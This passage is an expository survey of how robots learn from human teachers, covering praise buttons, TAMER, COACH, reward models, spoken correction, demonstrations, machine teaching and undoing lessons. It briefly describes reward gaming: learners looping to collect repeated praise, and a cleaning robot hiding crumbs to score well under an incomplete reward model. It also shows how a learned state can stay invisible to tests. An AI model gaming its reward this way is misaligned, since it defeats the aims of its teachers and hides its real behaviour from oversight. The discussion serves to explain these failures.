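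All but one of the participants managed to teach Sophie the task, although a software error interrupted four sessions. They sent an average of 0.77 messages per action, far more than the one per 50 actions in the example above, and the rate rose during the first three quarters of the session. But this was a short game with a cash prize of up to $10, and someone who lives with a robot for months will probably respond less often. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a follow-up with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the simulated robot so that it could use guidance. A second group of users then got significantly better results on several measures.

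People also judge the same action differently depending on what they expect of the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain green squares. In the first two rounds, one group's dog walked straight across the green, a second group's took a detour, and a third group's took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The participants rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats), and the researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step in the third round.

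| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but people tended to reward it as an improvement in the bad dog and punish it in the other two. If a learner treats these ratings as a fixed score for the step, the teacher will appear inconsistent.

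### How praise can teach a loop

Treating praise as ordinary reward can also give the robot a reason not to finish. Suppose a robot has to take three steps to reach a table, where the lesson ends. The teacher presses "good" after each step towards the table and does nothing when the robot steps back. Leaving out novelty and the weights, and with a discount of 0.9, walking straight to the table is worth

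1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

If the robot steps forward and back for ever, it gets a reward at every second step, and this is worth

1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + ... = 5.26

A robot that maximises reward will therefore keep stepping back to earn the same praise again. The teacher can prevent this by pressing "bad" at every backward step, which lowers the value of the loop to 0.53. But she has to notice the problem first, and a longer task has many more loops to block.

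*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to follow a path. Nearly all of them rewarded the dog along the way as well as at the goal. The dogs that ran on standard reinforcement learning went back to an earlier part of the path to collect more rewards, and people kept rewarding them.

Ho and colleagues think the participants meant their praise to tell the learner it was on the right track. A child whose father praises her for sharing may conclude that sharing is worthwhile and keep doing it when he is away. A learner that acts only for praise has no reason to continue once the praise stops. Huang and Weng's program partly guards against this by lowering its learning rate from 0.9 to about 0.3 after a reward. If an action's value came only from the button, one repetition without a reward would leave 70% of that value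 at the lower rate, compared with 10% at the higher one, but after five such repetitions at the lower rate only 17% would remain.

Understanding praise as information is harder for the learner, because it has to work out what the teacher meant. For example, a program that took the praise for Sophie's empty bowl as a comment on her last action would still have misunderstood it.

### TAMER and COACH

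TAMER, a method by W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, treats each response as a comment on a recent action. It learns to predict how the teacher would rate each action in each scene and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating. If the robot makes decisions quickly, TAMER divides each response among several recent actions to allow for the teacher's delay. In the example with the table, it learns that a step forward earns 1 and a step back earns 0, so it always steps forward and arrives. It doesn't add up future praise, so it has no incentive to follow the loop. However, the teacher has to comment on every part of the task, because TAMER doesn't learn by itself that an unpraised step leads to a praised one.

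*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes using TAMER to teach Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, to move around in response to people. The researchers extended the method to accept feedback on what the robot was about to do, so that a teacher could warn it before an accident. This works only if the robot shows what it intends to do early enough for the teacher to react.

TAMER assumes that a teacher's rating of an action stays the same as the robot improves, but the experiment with the dogs contradicts this. Teachers often praise an action less once the robot has mastered it. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example from their own robot, which unlearned correct behavior under TAMER when this happened.

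Their alternative, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), treats the response as a comparison with the robot's current behaviour. This comparison is the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the value of carrying on as usual. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The advantage of the detour is then 6 − 0 = 6 for a dog that always crosses the green, 0 for one that already takes the detour, and 6 − 10 = −4 for one that takes the shortest route.

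The formula matches the experiment in making the rating depend on what the dog did before, and in predicting praise for the detour only for the bad dog. But it predicts a rating of 0 for a dog that takes the detour again, whereas people gave that dog a clearly negative rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence against fixed ratings but weaker evidence for this formula.

COACH uses the response f to change the robot's policy directly:

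Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the robot takes action a in scene s, and θ stands for the numbers that determine its policy. Praise adjusts θ to make the action more likely, and blame makes it less likely. If the teacher does nothing, f is 0 and θ stays the same, so she can stop praising a mastered action without erasing it. To allow for her reaction time, the program applies each response to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier.

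MacGlashan and colleagues taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the normal delay in a person's response spanned 6 to 24 decisions. They also proved that COACH reaches a policy that no small change can improve, provided that the teacher's responses match the advantage. They note that to guarantee this match, the teacher would have to "peer inside" the robot to read its policy. An outside teacher can only estimate the policy by watching the robot, and may be wrong about situations she has rarely seen it in.

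### Reward models in current systems

SAIL's buttons, TAMER and COACH all need a person to respond while the robot is acting, which is impractical for a large neural network that learns from thousands of attempts. A common solution is a reward model, a second network that learns to predict human judgements and then scores the robot in the person's place. To train one, people can compare pairs of recorded attempts. If the model gives attempt A a score of R(A) and attempt B a score of R(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

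1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If two attempts score 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose the first. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The model can then score any number of new attempts, so human reaction time no longer matters and the robot does not have to wait for someone to press a button.

The factory robot of Amin and colleagues (2025) needs no human ratings of single movements, because the network that estimates its progress learns from whether whole attempts succeed or fail. If the estimates are accurate, this removes the incentive for the loop at the table, because a step back lowers the estimate by as much as the next step forward raises it.

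A reward model can also guide a learner after the teacher has left. In *Value Internalization* (2024), simulated agents learn an internal model of the rewards that others give them and use it when those rewards are no longer available. If the model is incomplete, the result resembles reward hacking, in which a learner scores well without doing what people wanted. For instance, a cleaning robot whose model associates success with a clean camera image could get a high score by pushing crumbs under a cupboard.

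A teacher who sees this can press "bad", but in such a system the press may only add an example to the reward model's training data. In that case, the robot changes only if the maker retrains the reward model and then uses it to train the robot again.

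## Teaching by words, demonstrations and the order of lessons

A teacher who can talk to a robot doesn't have to hold its arm or wait until it happens to try the right action. But a newborn robot doesn't connect the words "turn left" with any movement, so the teacher first has to make that connection with pushes and buttons. After that, she can use the words to teach other things.

### From sounds to commands

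Weng and Zhang taught SAIL 15 spoken commands this way, guiding it first and using the buttons later. To guide the robot, the trainer said a command and then pressed the touch or pressure sensor linked to the right effector, so that the robot moved just after hearing it. After 15 to 30 minutes with one trainer, SAIL typically followed about 90% of commands correctly.

To test SAIL, the trainer guided it by voice around the second floor of the Engineering Building. The robot didn't hold its heading perfectly, so he used the driving commands to adjust it on straight stretches as well as in turns. He gave each arm and eye command ten times, at different places.

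| Part of the robot | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Wheels | forward 92.8%, go right 89.3%, go left 88.9%, freeze 88.9%, backward 87.5% |
| Arm | up 100%, down 100%, left 90%, right 90% |
| Hand | open 90%, close 80% |
| Eyes | left, right, up and down 100% each |

Each command was tested ten times, so the gap between 80% for closing the hand and 100% for looking left is only two errors. The person who trained the robot also tested it, so the rates don't show how well SAIL would respond to another voice.

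### Teaching with learned words

Weng and Zhang then used communicative learning to teach SAIL to navigate. They first taught it commands such as "go ahead", "turn left", "stop" and "look right" by speaking each one while guiding the robot through the action. In the next stage, they told it what to do in each situation and no longer touched it. "Turn left" made SAIL turn by a fixed amount, and the robot learned to make that turn in similar surroundings without being told. It later drove along the corridors by sight at normal walking speed. In Weng and Hwang's classification, the first stage is type 2 learning, because the teacher imposes the action, and the second is type 0.

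Weng and Zhang say this training is more efficient and more precise than touching the robot, but they give no figures for the comparison. The fixed turn plausibly explains the precision, since a person rarely pushes with exactly the same force twice.

Spoken lessons carry a risk that pushes don't, because if SAIL responds to "turn left" by turning right, it may link the wrong turn to the scene in front of it. At the driving commands' error rate of roughly one in ten, a lesson of 20 commands would contain two wrong examples on average. The teacher can correct these mistakes only if she is watching.

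### Putting learned actions together

A robot that knows some commands can learn a new one as a sequence of them. Weng and Zhang call this action chaining and write it as

Cc → Cs1 → As1 → Cs2 → As2 ⇒ Cc → As1 → As2

Cc is the new, composite command. Cs1 and Cs2 are commands the robot already knows, and As1 and As2 are the actions they trigger. A single arrow means "followed by", and the double arrow means "develops into". For example, the teacher might say "hook" and then "up", wait for the gripper to rise, then say "left" and wait for it to move left. After enough lessons, "hook" alone should produce both movements.

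SAIL has never moved directly after hearing "hook", because another command always came in between. To link the word to the movements, the program stores what followed each situation, which Weng and Zhang call the situation's primed context. The word "up" followed "hook", and the upward movement followed "up". The program passes these predictions backwards, so that "hook" becomes linked to the upward movement, and the end of that movement to the next one. Q-learning spreads value backwards in a similar way, but SAIL learns what comes next whether or not anyone rewards it.

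SAIL learned four basic gripper movements and three that combined some or all of them. Weng and Zhang show the paths the gripper took but don't report how often it followed them correctly.

The order of the lessons matters because the robot must already know to raise its gripper at "up" when the teacher uses that word to explain "hook". If each basic command works 90% of the time, and errors are independent, a two-step demonstration succeeds 81% of the time and a four-step one 66%. At 80%, SAIL's rate for closing its hand, the figures fall to 64% and 41%. A teacher who wants long sequences should therefore practise the single commands first, because a small improvement in each greatly improves the whole sequence.

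### What teacher and learner must share

A robot may recognise a word without being able to identify what it refers to. A parent who says "cup" at breakfast could mean any of a dozen things on the table. In a newsletter edited by Oudeyer (2013), Katharina Rohlfing and Britta Wrede argue that recurring patterns of interaction, which they call "frames", help infants work out what is meant. In a labelling frame, the parent gets the child's attention, looks and points at an object, and names it. Once the child knows the pattern, only the name is new, so she has much less to work out.

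Parents also change how they demonstrate actions. Rohlfing and Wrede cite a study that Rohlfing conducted with the roboticist Yukie Nagai, in which parents held still after finishing a demonstration. The most eye-catching part of the scene then shifted from the parent's hands and face to the result. This style of demonstration, which researchers call "motionese", also includes larger and simpler movements, more repetition and more pauses. Long pauses before and after an action emphasise its starting point and goal, while short pauses in the middle emphasise its steps.

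In *Staged Development of Robot Skills* (2015), Ugur, Nagai and colleagues tested whether people would adopt this style with a robot arm and hand. The robot learned in three stages. It could already reach for an object and close its hand on contact, and in the first stage it discovered how to push, grasp and release by varying this movement. It then practised on objects of different shapes and sizes until it could predict, to within 5 cm, where a push or grasp would move them. It started to imitate people in the third stage.

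To imitate a demonstration, the robot divided it at the pauses and worked out how to reach each intermediate arrangement with its own actions. If there were no pauses, it picked an intermediate moment at random. Three people with engineering backgrounds, who didn't know how the robot processed demonstrations, had to teach it to move an object past a smaller one without disturbing the smaller one. They began with quick, continuous movements, then slowed down after watching the robot fail. One replaced a four-second arc with a nine-second demonstration that followed a rectangular path and included pauses.

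The tutors needed 14, 20 and 18 trials and began to teach in a suitable way only after the 9th, 14th and 13th. The robot divided up demonstrations the same way throughout, so the tutors had to adapt. Their success shows that people can work out a robot's conventions without looking inside it, but three engineers are a small and unusual sample. Telling them to "pause between the steps" might have prevented most of their failures.

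In his reply to Rohlfing and Wrede, Weng objects that frames are still brittle because people made their elements by hand. His example is a speech recogniser with built-in concepts of "silent" and "non-silent". He argues that no fixed threshold can separate the two, because what counts as silence depends on the context. The same objection applies to the rule that a pause marks a step. If a tutor stops halfway to cough, the robot gets an extra step she didn't intend.

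Weng's criticism is stronger against existing programs than against the idea of frames. Rohlfing and Wrede admit that current systems rely on symbolic concepts, and they want robots to learn frames through repeated interaction, though they say it is still unclear how. Weng agrees with them that nobody should define the pattern of interaction in advance. Yet SAIL's speech lessons also depended on a built-in convention that pressing a particular sensor moved a particular effector, so the disagreement is over how much to build in.

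### A robot that chooses its own lessons

In all these experiments, people decided what the robot should learn next. Nguyen's *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes robots that make this choice themselves. The robot measures how quickly it is improving and uses that rate to choose what to practise and how. Nguyen developed this approach, called socially guided intrinsic motivation, with Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and later Nicolas Duminy.

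If a robot's average miss over its last ten attempts has fallen from 20 cm to 12 cm on one task and from 5 cm to 4 cm on another, it will favour the first because it has improved by 8 cm there and only 1 cm on the second. When progress on the first task slows, the robot will switch to another task. Unlike Huang and Weng's novelty-seeking robot, it should also lose interest in a toy that keeps appearing in random places.

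In an early version, the robot alternated between practice and imitation on a fixed schedule. It had to learn to place a fishing rod's float at any chosen position. People demonstrated by moving its arm, and their movements had much the same shape for every target and differed mainly in size. Nguyen thinks this regularity makes human demonstrations easier to generalise from than those of an already trained robot.

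In a later version, the robot learned what each teacher was good at, then decided when to ask for a demonstration and which teacher to ask. It also chose whether to copy the teacher's movement or only aim for the same result. In Duminy's version, the robot could also ask how to break a task into parts.

Duminy, Nguyen and their co-workers tested this on a robot arm called Yumi, with tasks on four levels of difficulty. To move an object, for example, the robot could use two skills it had already learned, bringing the tip of its arm to the object and then carrying the object to the target. In a run of 10,000 learning rounds, the robot worked mainly on three easy kinds of task for about the first 1,000, then largely dropped them and turned to the most complex ones. It imitated teachers mostly at the beginning and later practised mostly alone. It asked teachers to show it movements for simple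 tasks and to give it the steps for longer ones.

The robot thus went from simple to complex without anyone giving it a schedule. The researchers had still defined the kinds of outcome it could aim for, whereas the programmer of Weng's developmental program isn't supposed to know these.

Choosing its own lessons also protects a robot from poor teaching. In another experiment, Nguyen compared a helpful teacher with one who kept repeating a few demonstrations. The robot did equally well with both because it could switch to other ways of learning, while one that chose among them at random did worse with the repetitive teacher.

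But this independence may also weaken a good teacher's influence. If a nurse wants a robot to carry cups slowly, but the robot measures progress only by whether the cup arrives, her slow demonstrations won't improve its results by that measure. The robot then has no reason to ask her for more.

### Correcting current robots in words

A vision-language-action model can follow many instructions from the first day because its training has already linked words to actions. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, showed that this training isn't enough for the model to handle corrections in the middle of a task. They added a second network that takes in the camera images and the person's words, every second or as soon as the person speaks or types. It then issues a simple command, such as "pick up the cup", which the vision-language-action model carries out. When a user told a robot clearing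 a table "that's not trash", the robot put down the bowl it had picked up.

Shi and colleagues ran 20 trials per task with each method, and the scorer didn't know which method was in use. A vision-language-action model alone did not react to corrections during a task. The two-level system chose the right command more than 40% more often than a version that used OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o as its upper level.

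The upper network was trained on recordings of robots at work, to which another AI model had added things a person might have said. When trained without these remarks, the network did not respond to corrections such as "this is not trash". The maker linked words to actions before delivery, using made-up conversations, whereas SAIL's teacher did so in person.

People can also talk a robot through an unfamiliar task one step at a time. *π0.7* (2026) describes using a series of detailed instructions, with no further training, to coach a robot to toast a bagel, a task missing from its training data.

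A correction may arrive too late for the robot to follow it. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulation, with an AI agent passing on the user's wishes. When a robot had already started on the wrong task, it completed the corrected one in only 7% of episodes, because its training had not prepared it to start partway through another task. When the robot instead opened its gripper and reversed its recent movements before following the new instruction, it completed 91% to 100% of misheard or changed requests, though this method can't undo effects such as spilled milk.

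Verbal advice about how to move can make a robot perform worse if it hasn't been trained to understand that advice. Zhang and colleagues added a small unknown drift to a robot's movements, which cut its success rate to 42%. Adding advice such as "push right, slightly" to the instruction lowered the rate further, to 16%, because the robot had only learned to follow tasks.

In this training, the program subtracted the estimated drift δ from the robot's planned movement a and used the result, a − δ, as the correct answer. If the robot plans to move 2 cm to the right and drifts 1 cm to the left, it should aim for 3 cm to the right. In half the examples, the program replaced the advice with advice for another drift and changed the answer to match. The same scene could then appear with "push right" and 3 cm or with "push left" and 1 cm, so the robot could succeed only by using the words. With the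 agent's advice, its success under random drift rose to 84%.

Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) avoided such training in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* by translating the words into a movement outside the robot's policy. A person watches a failed attempt and writes, for example, "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model extracts the direction, size and timing, and the program adds a brief downward push to the policy's movements during that second. "More" means 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows.

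This method can correct only movements that are too large or too small. Kwon and colleagues classified the failures of two vision-language-action models and found that movements of the wrong size were the problem in 23% of failing instructions for one model and 22% for the other. In most of the rest, the robot had misunderstood the task or picked the wrong object.

After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, the arm succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts at picking up and placing a familiar object. With one corrective sentence for each failing series of ten, it succeeded in all 30. The result was the same in a second test with a familiar object, and with a new object successes rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The arm failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. The researchers wrote all the sentences themselves, so it is still unclear how well ordinary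 users would judge the size and timing of a correction.

### One episode or a lasting change

When a user of *Hi Robot* says "leave it alone", the words replace the current command. Once the robot has complied, the user can tell it to return to what it was doing. The correction changes that one episode but not the networks' weights.

The sentences in Kwon and colleagues' study have a longer effect, because the program stores each one and replays it in later attempts at the same task. But the policy doesn't learn from them, and a new task or a further change in the surroundings requires a new sentence. Replaying a sentence can also do harm. In a simulated task with a microwave, one correction rescued five of nine failed attempts but made eight of 41 fail that would have succeeded without it.

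A correction changes the policy only if someone uses it for training. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes systems in which spoken corrections both help the robot through the current task and provide data for updating its policy. One example is *Yell at Your Robot* (Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and others, 2024). According to *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), corrections in that system can improve the part that chooses commands, but building the base policy required specially collected data and fine-tuning.

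*CoachSI* (2026) separates coaching from retraining. First, an AI coach watches the robot and tells it which part of a task to do next, such as putting a croissant in a pan before turning on the stove. The policy's weights stay fixed during these episodes. The developers then mix recordings of the episodes with human demonstrations and retrain part of the network.

SAIL learned on the spot, so a spoken "turn left" both directed the robot and taught it. The user of a current robot can't tell from a successful correction whether the robot has learned anything. Suppose she says "that's not trash" on Monday and the robot puts the bowl down. If it reaches for the bowl again on Tuesday, the correction probably didn't last. If it leaves the bowl alone, it may have learned from her, but Monday's words may still be part of its instructions, or the maker may have sent it new weights overnight.

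## How far lessons control the robot, and how to undo them

A lesson can last without changing what the teacher wanted to change. When she pushes SAIL's wheels, she acts directly on the movement she cares about. But the robot also makes choices before it moves, and she can influence those only through their results.

### Internal attention

SAIL has an attention selector that lets some sensor signals through and blocks others, both within and between vision, hearing and touch. For images, Weng and Zhang built nine layers of filters, each covering patches about 20% larger than those of the layer below, so the selector can pick out a small detail or a large part of the scene. The teacher can't control the selector directly, so she has to train it through reward or spoken instruction.

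Reward trains attention only if attending to the wrong thing leads to the wrong action. Suppose a teacher says "left" while holding a toy on the robot's left. The robot can attend to the word or the toy, and either leads to the correct turn 90% of the time. If the "good" button gives a reward of 1 and the "bad" button gives −1, both choices earn an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the word. If the teacher holds the toy on a random side instead, attending to the toy leads to the correct turn only half the time and earns an average of 0, while attending to the word still earns 0.8.

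Instructions are just as indirect. "Look at the corner" can steer the selector only if the robot has already linked those words to that kind of attention. The teacher can see where the cameras point, but not which part of the image the program is using.

### What lessons can reach and tests can show

Around 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave control theory two terms for these limits. Both refer to a system's state, the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do. A system is controllable if inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if an observer can work out its starting state from the known inputs and the outputs over a finite time. In the newsletter edited by Oudeyer, the roboticist Manuel Lopes applies this distinction to the debate about closed skulls, pointing out that some effects don't show in a system's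 outputs and that its inputs can't directly control some states.

Consider a robot with only two internal quantities, z1 and z2. At each step, the teacher gives a lesson u, and the quantities change to

z1′ = 0.5·z1 + u

z2′ = 0.9·z2 + u

A test shows z1 but not z2. If both start at 0 and the teacher gives a lesson of 1, both become 1. To undo the lesson, she then gives one of −0.5, which brings z1 back to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 but leaves z2 at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If she gives no more lessons, every later test will show 0, as if she had never taught the robot anything.

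This system is controllable but not observable. Two lessons, of −1.4 and then 0.45, would have returned both quantities to 0, but the teacher can work out these numbers only if she knows the factor 0.9, which she cannot learn from any test. The leftover 0.4 fades, falling below 0.01 after about 36 steps. With a factor of 1 it would never fade. That would do no harm as long as the robot's behaviour depended only on z1, but a new situation might make it depend on z2 too.

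Now suppose that the lesson reaches only z1 and that a test shows the sum of the two:

z1′ = 0.5·z1 + u

z2′ = 0.9·z2

output = z1 + z2

Two tests in a row, with no lesson in between, are enough to find both quantities. If the results are 5 and then 3.7, z2 was (3.7 − 0.5 × 5)/0.4 = 3 at the first test, and z1 was 2. The system is therefore observable, but it is not controllable, because z2 will go from 3 to 2.7 to 2.43 whatever the teacher does. She also cannot change the fixed weights in SAIL's value system.

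The teacher can still hide z2. Starting from z1 = 2 and z2 = 3, a lesson of −3.7 changes z1 to −2.7. By then z2 has faded to 2.7, so the two cancel and the test shows 0. She has to keep teaching to keep the test at 0. If she stops, the next two tests show 1.08 and 1.51, because z1 fades faster than z2.

A learning robot is harder to analyse than the linear model because the teacher doesn't have its equations. Even the number of quantities changes, since SAIL keeps adding prototypes. In the linear model, a lesson of 1 always adds 1, but the effect of a push on SAIL depends on what it has already learned. A push at a corner it has mastered may change almost nothing, while the same push at an unfamiliar corner creates a new memory.

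Testing is harder too. A teacher may be able to see what the robot knows about a corner only when the robot is at that corner. SAIL learns while it acts, so a test can change what the teacher is trying to measure. Its value system also chooses some actions at random. Engineers have extended Kalman's ideas to nonlinear systems and have related methods for finite-state machines, but both usually start from a model of the system, which an outside teacher lacks.

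### How few examples a teacher needs

The University of Wisconsin–Madison research page *Machine Teaching* also treats the learner as a system that a teacher steers through its training data. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose that data. The teacher already knows what the learner should end up with and looks for the smallest set of examples that will produce it, whereas machine learning starts with the data and produces a model from it.

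*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) explains the benefit with a threshold on a line. Suppose a robot has to learn, to within a millimetre, how close it may come to a person. The limit is between 0 and 1 metre, and the correct value is 0.3 metres. The teacher can label any distance "too close" or "fine".

If the distances are random, the robot knows only that the limit lies between the largest distance labelled "too close" and the smallest labelled "fine". With n random distances, the average gap is about 1/n of a metre, so narrowing it to a millimetre takes about 1,000 examples.

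A robot that chooses its own questions can do much better. It asks about 0.5 metres, then 0.25, then 0.375, and each answer halves the range in which the limit can lie. After ten answers, the range is 1/1,024 of a metre wide.

The teacher needs only two examples. She labels 0.2995 metres "too close" and 0.3005 metres "fine", so the limit must lie between them. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, a 2013 paper with an early version of this example, points out that a learner asking questions still has to search for the limit, while a teacher can guide the learner to it.

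| Required precision | Random examples | Questions chosen by the robot | Examples chosen by the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | about 100 | about 7 | 2 |
| 1 mm | about 1,000 | about 10 | 2 |
| 0.001 mm | about 1,000,000 | about 20 | 2 |

According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), the number of random examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error, while the number of chosen questions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Both results assume that the labels are all correct.

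The two-example lesson would be fragile with a real robot. If the robot's sensors misjudge distances by a centimetre, it may perceive the two examples in the wrong order, and no single limit would then fit both labels. The teacher would have to place her examples further apart or repeat them, and would lose some precision.

The teacher must also know how the robot learns. Suppose it has to learn how many degrees to turn for each centimetre it is off course, and the correct answer is 2. A learner that fits its examples exactly needs one demonstration, a turn of 2 degrees at 1 centimetre. But many programs pull their estimates towards 0 to avoid overreacting to single examples. Zhu and colleagues use a standard method of this kind, ridge regression, which for one example with input x and answer y gives

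estimate = xy/(x² + λ)

where λ is the strength of the pull. If λ = 0.5, the demonstration leaves the robot with an estimate of 2/1.5 = 1.33. Ten identical demonstrations bring it only to 1.90. A teacher who knows λ can instead start with an exaggerated turn of 3 degrees, and the robot learns exactly 3/1.5 = 2. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who is free to give such false answers a "lying teacher".

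If she doesn't know λ, she cannot be sure of teaching exactly 2 degrees with any finite set of examples, but she can test the robot to find λ. After one honest demonstration of 2 degrees, it turns 1.33 degrees, so she can calculate that λ is 0.5. A second demonstration of 3 degrees then brings the estimate to (2 + 3)/(2 + 0.5) = 2. If the robot's turns vary from one attempt to the next, she needs several tests to estimate λ.

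Zhu and colleagues suggest that a machine could also show people how to teach it. The machine could describe a good lesson without having the correct limit. For example, it could explain that someone who wants to teach a limit of 0.3 should give one example at 0.29 and another at 0.31.

### Teaching an unknown learner

An outside teacher usually doesn't know even the form of the learner's equation. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) examines what a teacher can achieve without knowing which kinds of rule the learner considers. The results can be very discouraging if she has to choose all her examples in advance.

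For a small version of their proof, take a robot that receives three readings for every scene. It uses only one of them and calls a scene safe if that reading is above some limit. The correct limit is 0 for each reading, but the teacher doesn't know which one the robot uses. There are six scenes:

| Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (−1, −2, −3) |
| (2, 1, 3) | (−2, −1, −3) |
| (2, 3, 1) | (−2, −3, −1) |

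The two scenes in the top row are enough for a robot that uses the first reading. But if the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), the robot has seen safe scenes only with a first reading of 2, so it may set its limit at 1.5 and call the missing scene unsafe. Omitting any other scene can cause the same kind of error, depending on which reading the robot uses, so she has to show all six. With 1,000 readings built on the same pattern, she would need 2,000 scenes, but only two if she knew which reading the robot used.

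This is a worst case, since most teachers know something about their robots. But it resembles the problem of the red poster at the corner, because examples that are enough to teach a robot that uses the shape of the corridor may be useless for one that uses colour.

Feedback restores much of the advantage. Dasgupta and colleagues propose a procedure in which every scene starts with a small weight and the teacher checks the learner's current answer for each one. The teacher repeatedly doubles the weights of the scenes the learner got wrong, until those weights add up to at least 1. A scene becomes a lesson once its weight passes a limit drawn at random beforehand. The learner then has to fit all the lessons so far, and the teacher checks its answers again. The scenes the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the most likely to become lessons.

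If the best possible lesson has t examples, there are m scenes and the learner considers N rules, the expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t·log₂(2m)) · ln(N/δ)

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With t = 2, m = 4,000, N = 4,001 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 285. That is far more than two but far fewer than 4,000, and the teacher needs to know nothing about the rules except roughly how many there are.

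The teacher needs few examples because it tests the learner so often. It checks all 4,000 scenes in each round, and there can be about 25 rounds, or 100,000 tests. At ten seconds per test, a physical robot would need almost 12 days. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure suits machines better than human learners. The procedure also assumes that the learner's rule stays the same during a test, which isn't true of SAIL.

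A learner that can express doubt needs fewer tests. In another version, it answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and it doesn't know when some rules it still considers possible give different answers for the scene. The teacher goes through the scenes once in random order and gives an example only when the learner doesn't know, which takes at most 4,000 tests. However, a robot whose only output is movement may hesitate for many reasons, so a teacher can't safely interpret hesitation as doubt.

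Dasgupta and colleagues tried the first procedure on artificial data in which 4,000 points formed two moon shapes. With 19 of those points, given in five batches, the learner came within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with all 4,000. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the procedure needed 4,445 images. So even with unlimited testing, how much the procedure reduces the number of examples depends heavily on the task.

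Even well-chosen tests can't always save the teacher from having to go through every case. Suppose the robot should never enter a room without being asked, but may have learned this rule with an exception for one room. Unless the teacher knows which room that might be, she has to test or teach every room, because the robot behaves perfectly in all the others.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied a different gap in the teacher's knowledge in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, where the teacher and the learner represent the same examples by different features, much as a person and a robot do. They proved that a teacher who gives the learner exams can make it learn faster than it would from ordinary training data.

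*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method closer to teaching a robot. The learner tries to infer the teacher's goal from demonstrations, while the teacher sees neither the learner's policy nor how it learns. At regular intervals, she tests the learner several times from every starting point, then demonstrates the task from the point where its performance falls furthest short of her own. With SAIL, the teacher would test every corner a few times and give the next lesson at the one where performance was worst.

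Sometimes the learner can't represent the correct rule at all. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) added this possibility to the model of Dasgupta and colleagues. SAIL had a similar difficulty at the bright windows, where its camera images were over-exposed.

The teacher may also be wrong about the learner. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) examines when a teacher's limited and noisy knowledge is still good enough. In the steering example, a teacher who believes that λ is 0.4 when it is 0.5 will demonstrate 2.8 degrees, and the robot will learn 1.87 degrees instead of 2. This error is small, but she will notice it only if she tests the robot afterwards.

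### Counter-lessons

A teacher who has taught SAIL the wrong thing can't simply ask it to delete the lesson. According to Michigan State University, a developmental program has to discard raw sensory data once it has used them for an update. The lesson remains only in the prototypes and values it changed, mixed with the effects of other lessons. Unless someone edits these directly, the usual remedy is to teach the robot to do something else in the same situation.

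A corrective lesson may leave the old lesson in place. Suppose a teacher wrongly pushes SAIL left at a corner in the morning, then corrects it by pushing it straight ahead in the afternoon, when the light is different. If the afternoon images differ enough from the morning ones, the program adds new prototypes and keeps the old ones. SAIL now goes straight ahead every afternoon, but the next morning it turns left again because the scene matches an old prototype better.

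Rewards can leave similar traces. In the earlier Q-learning example, looking at the toy had a final value of 0.8, and the left turn before it had 0.576. If the teacher later finds the robot already looking at the toy and presses "bad", the value of looking falls to 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.64. The left turn still has a value of 0.576, so the robot will tend to turn left again. When it does, and no next action has a value above 0, the value of turning drops to 0.2 × 0.576 = 0.115. A teacher who leaves after pressing "bad" once won't see this last part of the correction.

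The teacher can reduce the risk by repeating the counter-lesson under the conditions in which the robot learned the mistake, and at the steps leading up to the mistake. To do this, she must have noticed those conditions and still remember them.

A counter-lesson can erase more than the teacher intended. Training a neural network on new examples can damage what it learned from old ones, because the same weights store both. Weng and Zhang cite memory loss as one reason ALVINN, a neural-network driving system from Carnegie Mellon University, would have difficulty with complex indoor scenes. A teacher who corrects how such a system handles one corner should therefore recheck the others.

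### Rollback

Restoring an earlier copy of everything the robot has learned avoids both problems. Michigan State University envisages downloading a robot's "brain" to move it to a new body. The same download could serve as a backup, and nobody would have to understand what is in it. SAIL's disks together held 27 gigabytes, so a complete copy would fit on a memory stick today.

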